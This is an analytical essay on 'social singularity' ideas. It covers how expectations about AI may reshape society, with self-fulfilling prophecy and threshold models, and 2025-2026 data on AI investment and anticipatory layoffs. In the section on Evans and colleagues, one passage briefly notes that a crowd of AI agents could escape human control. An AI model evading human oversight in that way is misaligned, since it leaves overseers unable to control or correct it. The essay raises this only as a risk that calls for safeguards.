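Splitting the singularity in two is an older idea. Chace (2015), in *Two Singularities*, put an "economic singularity" well before the technological one. He expected automation to make most people unemployable within about three decades. A universal basic income would keep them fed, but he did not think it would be enough, because a small minority would own nearly everything and do all the remaining work. He feared this minority would be tempted to separate from everyone else, physically and mentally as well as economically. The order of events matches Jedlička's "social first" case, but in Chace's account the cause is automation that has actually happened.

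In *Automation, Innovation and Work*, Johannessen and Sætersdal add a third singularity, the "social singularity", by which they mean the consequences of the technological and economic singularities for democracy, bureaucracy and social institutions. Johannessen expects the result to be a move from representative democracy to "genuine democracy". This reverses Jedlička's main idea, since society changes after the machines and because of them. This use of the phrase would fit only the loosest of his three definitions, the one that covers AI's "actual emergence".

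*Rationality Under AI Mediation*, a post submitted to the discussion site LessWrong, distinguishes a future technological singularity from an "epistemic" one that has already begun. Software now screens job applications and selects the news before any person sees them. A rejected applicant cannot find out why, and two people who argue about an event may have seen different evidence. The post argues that even perfectly aligned AI would not solve this problem, because people still could not challenge a decision that nobody made for a reason. The worry is real, but the post's sweeping "law" of collapse rests on illustrations, and LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post for relying on a language model.

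"Psychosocial singularity" is an even looser term, a metaphor in which AI, like a black hole, distorts people's thinking more strongly the closer they get to it. Someone who expects the world to end or be transformed within a few years may abandon any project that would take ten years. That would be an anticipatory response in Jedlička's sense, but the metaphor mostly concerns a small community around AI development.

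### An intelligence explosion made of many minds

Good imagined one ultraintelligent machine designing the next. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who belong to a research team at Google, think the picture of a single titanic mind is almost certainly wrong. They expect the explosion to be "plural, social, and deeply entangled with its forebears", meaning people.

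They argue partly from history. Primate intelligence, they write, grew with the size of the social group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions that outlived their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding the economy they served. On this view, every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of combining minds, and AI continues the pattern because language models learn from the record of human communication.

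Their other evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reasoning models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. In an earlier study, members of the same group found that these chains often read like a debate, in which one perspective makes a proposal and others question or check it. They then primed and amplified this back-and-forth, and concluded that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves, and base models rewarded only for correct answers became more conversational without further prompting.

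Developers now shape a model's behaviour mostly with human feedback, rewarding the answers that people prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of interacting agents. Human societies also rely on roles. A courtroom works no matter who the judge is, because everyone knows what a judge may do. Evans and colleagues want similar institutions for AI agents, in which one system checks another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm.

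The experiments are good evidence that arguing improves reasoning, but much weaker evidence about who will hold power. The voices in a chain of thought share one set of weights, and usually one owner. A company that ran a million copies of its best model would have a society of agents, but it would control all of them, and they might all share the same flaw.

In 2012, Hutter distinguished a world of free agents from one that contains a single individual or a tightly controlled society. He expected a society of interacting agents as the default, and he expected competition for computing resources among free agents to produce ever greater intelligence. He also thought that such a society would certainly speed up, as measured by outside clocks, but would not necessarily become more intelligent.

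Good's feedback loop does not need a single mind. A crowd of AIs doing research could design its own successors as well as one machine could, and perhaps faster. Evans and colleagues warn that belief in a "monolithic singularity" leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. They may be right, but a crowd of agents could also escape human control, so having many agents instead of one changes the kind of safeguards needed more than it reduces the need for them.

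"Social" in this account describes what the intelligence is made of. The account discusses expectation only in its complaint about policy. If that complaint is fair, it gives a small example of a belief about future AI already affecting how people govern AI.

### A singularity two centuries old

The sociologist James Evans, one of the three, had earlier joined the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the psychologist Alison Gopnik in arguing that it is a category error to see large models as on their way to becoming self-motivated agents. Evans now writes about agents that copy themselves and split up tasks. Farrell and Shalizi, by contrast, hold in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution.

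The idea goes back to a short 2010 essay by Shalizi, which Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes at length. Shalizi found the supposed marks of the singularity in the nineteenth century: technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, life changed in massive and disorienting ways, old limits of space and time fell away, and people merged their lives with machines.

He also saw markets and bureaucracies as inhuman intelligences of a sort, which process information on a vast scale and do not care about the people inside them. In 2010 he thought the process was over by the end of 1918. Farrell drops that end date and writes of a continuing "Slow Singularity", with electrification, computers and now AI as successive stages.

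In Farrell's account, AI matters as a *social technology*, a systematic way of reorganising relations between people. A language model connects its user with the many people who wrote the text it learned from, though the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. Markets and bureaucracies also connect strangers through a mechanism that none of them fully sees. Farrell argues that great inventions spread slowly because they require new social arrangements, and people fight over which arrangements to adopt and who will benefit. He offers this as an alternative both to forecasts of imminent superintelligence and to the view of AI as normal technology.

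The account is right about the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and it usefully corrects the view that technology alone transforms society. It is weaker on superintelligence, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity, because nothing in the nineteenth century came near Good's ultraintelligent machine. Shalizi himself wrote that markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". A market can produce a price for wheat that no planner could calculate, but it cannot prove a theorem or design a better market.

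Farrell and Shalizi also wrote in May 2026 that people could rig language models to produce text that loosely approximates human reasoning. That description already seems to understate what the models can do, given the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, that Bauschard pointed to six months later.

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, trace the process back even further, to the first toolmakers about 2.5 million years ago. Tools and knowledge help people understand their surroundings and so alter them, and the altered surroundings then require better understanding. Farming, for instance, created settlements, which needed storage, forecasts and a division of labour. Veitas and Weinbaum prefer the term "intelligence expansion" to Good's "explosion" because it covers slow growth as well as fast.

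They also anticipated part of Jedlička's shift of attention, arguing that the "brink of Singularity" is more important and informative than any speculation about the singularity itself. They worried that change was outrunning people's ability to model it, and Pedersen later said roughly the same about AI. The future they hoped for resembles Borders's, with fluid coalitions in place of nation states, though it depends on an age of abundance that he does not require. But their brink is a long, continuous transition that people live through, and they do not claim that expecting the singularity drives it.

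### The accounts compared

| Account | What breaks | What causes the break | Relation to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedlička | The social order, sharply enough to redirect AI | Expectation of a technological singularity | May follow, change course or never arrive |
| Borders | Hierarchies in states and firms | Networks that make central control unnecessary | Runs in parallel; not required |
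| Pedersen | People's ability to make collective decisions about machines | AI surprises and expectations that outpace human attention | Not required |
| Chace | Paid work, and perhaps capitalism | Automation of most jobs | Comes later |
| Johannessen and Sætersdal | Democracy, bureaucracy and other institutions | Technological and economic singularity | Machines smarter than people come first |
| *Rationality Under AI Mediation* | Shared evidence and the power to contest decisions | Algorithms already in use | A separate event, probably later |
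| "Psychosocial singularity" | Clear thinking among people close to AI | Extreme hopes and fears about AI | The prospect is enough |
| Evans and colleagues | The old limits on collective intelligence | Interaction among many people and AI agents | Emerges from a society, not a single mind |
| Farrell and Shalizi | The pre-industrial way of life | Two centuries of linked technical and social change | Not required; they doubt the usual picture |
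| Veitas and Weinbaum | Nothing at any one moment | Tools and knowledge reinforcing each other | Less important than the approach to it |

Pedersen's account is the closest to Jedlička's, because both describe a society that breaks over machines nobody has built yet. In Pedersen's account, that society can no longer make coherent decisions about AI, whereas in Jedlička's it responds strongly enough to change AI's course.

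The same event could be a social singularity under both Pedersen's definition and the one that requires redirection. Governments that cannot agree on a policy might still panic one after another and close their data centres, which would change AI's course without anyone having chosen the result. But the paralysis could also leave AI companies free to carry on as planned. Pedersen would count that as a social singularity too, but it would not meet the other definition.

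## How expectation can change society suddenly

A social singularity can happen only if a belief about future AI quickly changes what people do today. For about a century, sociologists and economists have studied beliefs that have this effect, usually in banks, elections and riots. They can explain quite well why such changes are sudden, but they can't predict how a society will change.

### The bank run

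The usual starting point is a sentence by the American sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, explained it with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms more depositors. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so within two days the bank fails and the rumour comes true.

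Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that makes people act in a way that brings it about. He discussed the opposite case, the self-defeating forecast, only in a footnote. He pointed out that neither happens in astronomy, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks the process into steps:

1. One depositor believes that the bank is failing and withdraws her money.
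2. A second depositor sees this, comes to believe the same thing and withdraws his.
3. Each withdrawal makes the next more likely, until the bank fails.

Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misread what happened. The depositors think the bank was doomed anyway, but they ruined it. He also proposes testing whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. This resembles the test for whether expectation caused a social break.

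People may act on a rumour they only half believe, because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a depositor has $1,000 in the bank and would pay $10 to avoid a wasted trip there. She should withdraw her money if she thinks the chance of collapse is above 1%. Similarly, a student might change courses because of a small chance that AI will make a profession worthless. A break could therefore happen before most people are convinced that superintelligence is coming. The argument is weaker for expensive actions. A government would be unlikely to close its country's data centres on a 1% chance unless it feared something enormous.

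Real banks have survived runs better than the bank in Merton's story. Biggs reviewed statistical studies of American panics and found that runs forced some solvent banks to suspend withdrawals, but found little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail. This was true even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story. Large depositors knew more about the banks' finances, and their confidence kept the solvent ones from failing.

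It is hard to say who would have the large depositor's role in a panic about AI. Staff at the leading companies know what their unreleased systems can do, but nobody can inspect a future system the way a depositor can inspect a bank's balance sheet. False beliefs about superintelligence may therefore last longer than false beliefs about a bank.

Merton's concept covers only beliefs that start out false. The broader term *performativity* covers any forecast, theory or model that affects the thing it describes, whether or not it was accurate to begin with. For example, traders who trust a theory's estimate of what a share is worth will buy below that price and sell above it, which pushes the price towards the estimate. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives examples from software. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently,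 which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

Facts still limit what a belief can do. Biggs describes an experiment in which users could download songs from a website that displayed each song's popularity. Partway through, the researchers secretly reversed the rankings. The least popular songs gained listeners and the favourites lost them, but the very best songs gradually climbed back. Similarly, a belief that superintelligence is near can attract money and engineers, but it cannot make an unworkable method work.

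### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that statistics and economic theory alone could not produce a valid economic forecast. People would react to a published forecast and so change the economy. A forecaster might correct for the reaction, but people would then react to the correction, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed how a forecast could still be correct after people reacted to it, as did Herbert Simon the same year.

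Let F be the published probability of an event, and let g(F) be its actual probability once people have responded to the forecast. The forecast is consistent if

F = g(F).

Suppose the event is that somebody builds a superintelligence within ten years, and that

g(F) = 0.8 − 0.6F.

If nobody expects a superintelligence, nobody takes precautions, and the probability that one arrives is 80%. If everyone is certain that it is coming, restrictions reduce the probability to 20%. If people believe a published forecast F, and the probability falls linearly as their expectation rises, the forecast is correct when F = 0.8 − 0.6F, which gives F = 0.5. A forecaster who publishes 50% will be right, even though the forecast itself changes the probability.

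If a forecaster ignores how people will react and publishes 80%, the actual probability drops to 32%. Publishing 32% raises it to 61%, publishing 61% lowers it to 44%, and further corrections approach 50%. The corrections converge because each error is only 0.6 times the previous one. If people reacted so strongly that the slope was steeper than −1, each correction would land further from the correct forecast, though a correct forecast would still exist. In *Reflexive Prediction*, their 1965 reply to a critic, Grunberg and Modigliani warned that their theorem doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will eventually reach it.

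Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing of a square that has F along the bottom and g(F) up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where F = g(F). So a consistent forecast exists whenever g is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Governments may react to a forecast suddenly instead of gradually. Suppose they do nothing while the published probability is below 50% and ban the research as soon as it reaches 50%. If the actual probability is 90% without the ban and 10% with it, no single forecast is right. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who chooses at random between forecasts can still be right on average. Here, publishing 49.9% half the time and 50% the other half would work,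 because the event would then happen about half the time. But being right on average requires many similar events, and the first superintelligence can appear only once.

Perdomo also shows that a forecast can be consistent but nearly useless, because it can match the outcomes it helps to create without explaining any of the variation in them. Forecasters may not even want to publish a consistent forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every standard scoring rule gives a better score to some other forecast in some cases.

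Suppose that g(F) = 0.2 + 0.5F, so the consistent forecast is 40%. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty for publishing 40% is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. Publishing 0% lowers the actual probability to 20% and the expected penalty to 0.20. The false forecast scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. An AI company that predicts its own success can also steer, since it can spend billions to make the prediction come true.

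### How a small change produces a jump

With the downward-sloping line in the first example, a slightly different g would give a slightly different answer. A response that reinforces the forecast can behave very differently. Suppose the event is now that governments halt the training of new AI systems this year. Investors who expect a halt withdraw their money, and officials who expect other countries to stop lose their main reason to continue. Few of them act on a 5% chance, many change course somewhere in the middle, and by 95% nearly all have done so. An S-shaped curve with these properties is

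g(F) = a + (1 − a)(3F² − 2F³),

where a is the probability of a halt if nobody expects one. F = 1 is always a solution, because a halt that everyone is sure of will happen. Any other solutions satisfy

2F² − F + a/(1 − a) = 0,

which has real solutions only if a is at most 1/9, or about 11.1%.

| Chance of a halt if nobody expects one (a) | Consistent forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0%, 50%, 100% |
| 5% | 6%, 44%, 100% |
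| 10% | 17%, 33%, 100% |
| 11% | 22%, 28%, 100% |
| 12% | 100% only |

The middle value is a tipping point. When a is 10%, a forecast of 30% produces an actual probability of about 29%, and expectations fall back towards 17%. A forecast of 35% produces slightly more than 35%, and expectations rise to 100%. A rumour, speech or accident that moved the forecast from 30% to 35% would decide the outcome.

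A jump can also happen without such a shock. As *a* rises from 0% to 11%, perhaps over many years, the lowest consistent forecast rises slowly from 0% to 22%. At 12%, the only consistent forecast is 100%. If *a* later falls back to 5%, expectations do not return to 6%, because 100% is still consistent and people already believe it. The change is therefore sudden and lasting, as a social singularity requires.

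The curve is invented, and its numbers don't describe actual governments, but the underlying result is standard. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling's main finding from his work on such curves was that one set of preferences can lead to several stable outcomes. Suggested applications include jaywalking, bank runs and revolutions.

The harder problem is that nobody knows which way the curve slopes for AI. Researchers disagree about this even for elections, which were Simon's example. A poll may move voters toward the leading party (a bandwagon effect) or toward the trailing one (an underdog effect). *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* describes a continuing dispute over which effect is normal, and suggests that the answer may depend on the country and the type of election. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling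 the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, trace the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness. If they are right, the same poll can move different voters in opposite directions.

### A hundred people in a square

These equations treat the public as a single curve. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, built a similar curve from individuals. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of other people who must act before that person will. In a riot, for example, someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 will join only after 80 others have.

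Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. Then he changed one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one rioter.

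The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a group of solid citizens with one troublemaker. Inferring what people want from what a crowd does is therefore risky.

H(r) is the number of people whose threshold is r or lower. If r people are rioting, H(r) people will riot at the next step. The riot stops growing when r = H(r), which has the same form as F = g(F). In the first crowd, H(r) is one more than r until everyone has joined. In the second, H(1) is 1, so the riot never grows beyond one person.

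Gaps of exactly one person are artificial, so Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, his equation gives a riot of about four people. If it is 13, the riot spreads to everybody. The average threshold is the same in both crowds, but the second has a few more people with very low thresholds. A survey showing that average worry about AI had not changed for years would therefore not rule out a sudden revolt.

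Granovetter did not try to explain why people have the thresholds they do. Expectations about AI could be one influence. An engineer who would have joined a walkout only after 50 colleagues might join after five if she came to believe that superintelligence was two years away. If a report lowered a few people's thresholds in this way, their joining could lead many people who had never read it to join too.

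In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) used computer simulations in which people sometimes act a little too early or too late, and found that most of the unpredictability disappeared. In the square, the riot resumes if just one of the two people with a threshold of 2 acts a moment early.

Macy and Evtushenko also studied groups with too few instigators to get started. Chance actions could set off these groups too, especially large ones, and they think such "spontaneous instigation" may explain surprises like the Arab Spring. In a population of millions, a trigger is then likely to come sooner or later, and how strongly people feel matters more than who happens to be present. Collective behaviour is therefore somewhat less mysterious than Granovetter's example suggests, though both results come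 from models, not observed riots.

### Opinions that people hide

In a 1989 article on unanticipated revolutions, the economist Timur Kuran argued that people often conceal what they think, which he called "preference falsification". Someone who privately hates a government may praise it in public because dissent is dangerous. Dissent becomes less dangerous as more people join in, so each person has a point at which speaking out becomes easier than continuing to pretend.

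A revolution can surprise the people who carry it out because each of them knows their own discontent but sees only what others do in public. 99 people waiting for somebody else to go first look the same as 99 loyal citizens. The police, the opposition and foreign experts all see the same calm. Once the government falls, people talk freely about their old grievances, and some invent new ones. This makes the revolution look inevitable in hindsight, although hardly anyone foresaw it.

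Similar pressures probably exist around AI. An employee whose savings are in company shares has a reason to keep quiet about her fears, as does a minister whose government is trying to attract AI investors. People can also hide enthusiasm, like an illustrator who uses AI tools but belongs to a union that condemns them. So concealment could precede a sudden turn towards AI or against it.

Hidden thresholds make Kuran's theory plausible but also hard to test, because they can explain any revolution after the event and any period of calm before one. Anonymous surveys offer a partial check, since a wide gap between what people say privately and what they say in front of colleagues would be a warning sign. But people may not know what they would do if thousands of others were already protesting.

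### The other mechanisms in Jedlička's paper

*Why do we need social singularity?* cites Granovetter and Kuran only briefly, to explain why upheavals are hard to predict. Most of the paper describes other mechanisms, several of which are slow on their own.

**Mobilisation** turns a shared opinion into organised action. Jedlička's main example is Marx, whose analysis of industrial society gave workers' movements an identity and a goal, and gave their enemies something to organise against. He imagines a similar contest between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence. He notes that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier displaced workers.

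Building a movement usually takes years, but it can prepare a break by lowering thresholds. A strike fund, for example, makes it safer to be among the first to walk out. If loyalists mobilise in response, they might contain the radicals, or each side's growth might frighten the other into growing faster. Jedlička cites research in which polarisation becomes a runaway process once it passes a certain point. This escalation is the mechanism in his paper most likely to cause a break. But he describes both groups as reacting mainly to existing AI, so their conflict would not by itself be a social singularity.

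**Lock-in** makes an early choice hard to reverse because many people have come to rely on it. In Britain, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a conflict between railways that used different track widths. In the United States, which had more than twenty gauges, the Union victory in the Civil War sped up the adoption of a common gauge. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI, such as whether companies let anyone download their models, to have similar lasting effects on later systems.

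Lock-in normally prevents sudden change, but it can make the results of one permanent. Controls that governments impose in a panic may last for decades if companies build their products around them. Lock-in can also end abruptly, because it depends partly on what people expect others to do. Railways in the American South kept a wider gauge for two decades after the Civil War, then converted most of their track in about two days in 1886. No railway wanted to convert alone, but all were willing once they knew that the others would. Careful planning allowed them to do this without a panic.

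Countries diverge slowly because their differences come from laws and institutions that took generations to form. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's welfare systems may soften the effects of job losses, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control both the use of AI and what the public hears about it. He thinks this control might reduce social tension in China. Kuran's theory gives a reason to doubt this, because a state that punishes complaints loses its best source of information about discontent. Such a country might look calm for longer and then change more suddenly.

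**Attachment** to AI develops one person at a time. Jedlička describes a controlled study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and went to them for comfort while their mothers were away. He expects people to form stronger bonds with talking robots, and some of these users to defend AI politically. Such bonds could change family life enormously over a generation, but they would not change society suddenly unless somebody tried to take the robots away.

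**Reactance** is the psychologist Jack Brehm's term for the urge to recover a freedom that one has lost or is about to lose. It can be immediate, and a threat is enough to trigger it, so people may react to AI that does not exist yet. A plan to let AI systems assign children to schools could cause protests before anyone had written the software. Reactance can also lead people to defend AI. Someone who has talked to an AI companion every evening for three years might resent a ban on it more than any rule the companion imposed.

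### Claims that it will happen anyway

People who call superintelligence inevitable are in effect publishing a forecast of 100%. If everyone believed it and the response were g(F) = 0.8 − 0.6F, their precautions would reduce the actual probability to 20%. The claim of inevitability is consistent only if g(1) = 1, meaning that a superintelligence is certain to arrive once everyone is convinced it will.

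*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces confident predictions of a transformation from Vinge to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and separates writers who consider it certain from those who consider it likely. Companies and governments that are sure somebody will build AGI have a strong reason to build it first. The paper concludes that if AGI does become inevitable, much of the reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. Merton described war in almost the same way. Two countries that think a war between them is inevitable stockpile weapons, each sees the other's defences as a threat, and eventually they fight.

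This fits Biggs's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the competitors misunderstand what they are doing and would stop racing if they no longer believed in inevitability. Some would probably continue, since AI well short of AGI already earns money and has military uses. Belief in inevitability probably speeds up the race more than it sustains it.

Believing that a change is inevitable can also discourage its opponents, who may see no point in resisting. But believers often work very hard for a future they consider certain. Biggs observes that Marxism presented revolution as both a scientific prediction and an ideal, and that this combination is illogical but powerfully motivating. Predictions about AI often combine the two as well. Because of reactance, claims of inevitability could also provoke resistance, since telling people they have no choice threatens their freedom.

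The claims also benefit some of the people who make them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) calls them politics masked as predictions. He argues that AI executives who warn of a catastrophe present themselves as the only people able to prevent it, which helps them raise money and avoid regulation, and draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers. Companies do benefit when people believe their products will be all-powerful, but that does not make the belief false. Warnings of extinction would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, since they give governments a strong reason to regulate.

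In other forecasts, AI saves the world or ends it. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) compares these forecasts with religious prophecies, which tend to follow a common pattern. The world is corrupt, a prophet warns of a catastrophe, a time of suffering follows, humanity nearly dies out, a higher power intervenes, and paradise begins. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the time of suffering and the researcher who learns to control superintelligence is the saviour. Thelot concludes that the warnings should be treated more as an expression of old anxieties than as a guide for policymakers. That does not follow, because a real danger, such as nuclear war, could also fit the pattern.

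The comparison is more useful for explaining how such stories affect people. Someone who believes upheaval is necessary to reach paradise may accept job losses that would otherwise bring protests. A prophecy of doom usually comes with instructions to repent or prepare, and most people who warn that AI could end the world want their warning to prevent that outcome. But the warning can have the opposite effect on a listener who decides that if somebody is going to build such an AI, it should be his own country. Jedlička also thinks these images can justify either acceleration or restraint.

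Most prophecies don't change what happens. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, whom Fisher and Severini count as a forerunner of the singularity writers, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, and no government acted on it. A forecast can change events only if it reaches people who can influence them. Forecasts of superintelligence are unusual because many of the people trying to build it believe them.

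If developers and governments respond to a forecast in opposite ways, their reactions can offset each other and be hard to see. Suppose the probability of superintelligence would be 40% if nobody expected it. A published forecast F makes developers work faster, which adds 0.5F to the probability, and makes governments impose restrictions, which subtracts 0.6F. The actual probability is then g(F) = 0.4 − 0.1F, and the consistent forecast, the one that equals the probability it produces, is about 36%. The actual probability stays between 30% and 40% whatever the forecast, so an observer might conclude that forecasts hardly matter. But if governments stopped responding, the consistent forecast would rise to 80%, and if developers stopped instead, it would fall to 25%.

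A prediction of a social singularity can also make one more or less likely. AI companies that expect a revolt can share their profits more widely or hire more guards, and either might prevent it. Activists who expect one may decide that it is finally safe to join a lone protester.

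## Has the expectation of advanced AI already changed its course?

During 2025 and 2026, technology companies committed trillions of dollars, employers froze hiring and legislators drafted laws, partly because of what they thought AI would become. To count as a social singularity, any of these changes would have to result from expectations about AI, break sharply with how society worked before, and redirect AI's course. Expectations probably have changed AI's course already, by leading companies to fund faster progress. But this has happened without a sharp break in society, and nothing so far clearly meets all three conditions.

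### Investment

By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, leases, equipment and energy, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion. A similar count in July, which left out Oracle, came to about $2.4 trillion.

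These commitments are for future spending, and some, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon, have nothing to do with AI. Future leases make up $1.3 trillion of the total, and some run for 30 years. The companies also report their figures in different ways. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) covers a separate analysis in which Morgan Stanley found roughly $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments at seven companies, plus about $770 billion in debt and leases on their balance sheets. The two totals probably include many of the same contracts, so adding them together would count those contracts twice.

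Annual spending is a better guide to what has happened. Fortune (2026) put the combined capital spending of the four largest cloud companies at just over $200 billion in 2024 and expected it to approach $700 billion in 2026.

A company might build a data centre because its existing ones are full, because it expects more customers for AI of roughly today's quality, or because it expects far more capable AI. If everyone believed that AI had stopped improving, only the last reason would disappear. The companies do not break down their commitments by reason, so nobody can say exactly how much of the $3 trillion reflects an expectation of far more capable AI.

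Customers' orders for cloud computing may reflect expectations of advanced AI as well as ordinary demand. The big cloud providers hold contracts worth an estimated $2 trillion in future revenue. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* attributes over $1 trillion of that to OpenAI and Anthropic, which could sign such large deals because of the money that had flowed into them. They need computing power to serve their present users and to train the next generation of models. About half of the apparent demand therefore comes from the two customers with perhaps the strongest belief in far more powerful AI, and their ability to pay depends partly on investors who share that belief.

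The companies' cash flow also suggests that they are building well ahead of demand. Stanciuc reports that the spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in history, into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on running and expanding the business than it brings in. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to be positive again in 2028. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off.

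However, companies can build ahead of demand without expecting superintelligence. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compared the build-out to the early years of AWS, its cloud business. Amazon invested in AWS for years before demand caught up, and AWS now brings in more than $40 billion a quarter. If Jassy's comparison describes his real reasons, much of Amazon's spending is an ordinary bet on future customers.

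Share prices are equally hard to interpret. Pedersen reported in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* that AI-related companies had produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT, and 80% of its earnings growth. The earnings suggest that investors are paying for real profits as well as hopes. But a chipmaker's profits come largely from companies that are building data centres, so some of those earnings result from the boom and can't be used to justify it.

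The investment boom has very probably changed the course of AI by speeding it up. With three times the annual investment, developers can train larger models and run more experiments. They would have had much less computing power if companies had built only enough for existing customers.

There has been no break in society. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction jobs exposed to data centres are 319,000 above trend, or about 0.2% of American payroll jobs. AI hardware investment in the United States is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. This is an enormous sum for one technology, but the country has not reorganised around AI.

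A crash might disrupt society more than the boom has. If investors lost faith in AI, spending could collapse within months, and AI's course would change again. Although the crash would not have happened without the earlier expectation of a technological singularity, its cause would be people losing that expectation, which fits the definition of a social singularity badly.

### Jobs cut for what AI might do

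Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, who runs the Return on AI Institute, argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that companies were laying people off because of AI's potential, not its performance, citing a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries. According to HRTechCube's *Study*, a press release for the full report, only 2% of organisations had made large cuts tied to AI they had put to use, while nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring because they expected productivity gains.

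HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* adds that 60% of organisations had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI. The report concludes that anticipatory cuts, actual or planned, are thirty times as common as cuts that followed real use. That ratio is probably too high. It seems to come from dividing 60% by 2%, but the 2% covers only large cuts, while the 60% appears to include smaller ones. The ratio also compares organisations, not jobs, so a company that cut three jobs counts as much as one that cut three thousand.

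The executives were also describing their own motives. Preparing for AI sounds like a better reason for layoffs than having hired too many people in 2021, and it is hard to tell from a survey which reason was the real one. ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet* notes that the institute's sponsor is Scaled Agile, which promotes its own model for building AI into a company's work. This might make the report's praise for training and measurement less reliable, but it gives no obvious reason to exaggerate layoffs made in anticipation of AI.

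*AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, gives a much lower survey figure for actual cuts. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. Two-thirds said AI had caused little or no change in total employment. Even so, 39% expected reductions over the following year. Some respondents may not have counted a cut made in advance as "due to AI", but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14% and 60%. McKinsey's figures are probably a better guide to how many companies have cut jobs, while the institute's are a better guide to how many executives say they are acting on expectations.

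Other surveys also suggest that companies have cut jobs before AI could do the work. Tim Walsh, who heads the American business of the accounting firm KPMG, told Axios that most companies could not yet see a return on the AI they were deploying. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) also cites an earlier KPMG survey in which 35% of chief executives worldwide planned AI-related reductions in some areas over the next two to five years. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a Gartner study in which 80% of companies reported workforce reductions, with no link to higher returns. If companies had mostly cut jobs that AI was already doing well, those that made cuts should have had better returns.

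Companies openly blame AI for few layoffs. Goldman counted 208,000 such layoffs in the United States from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026.

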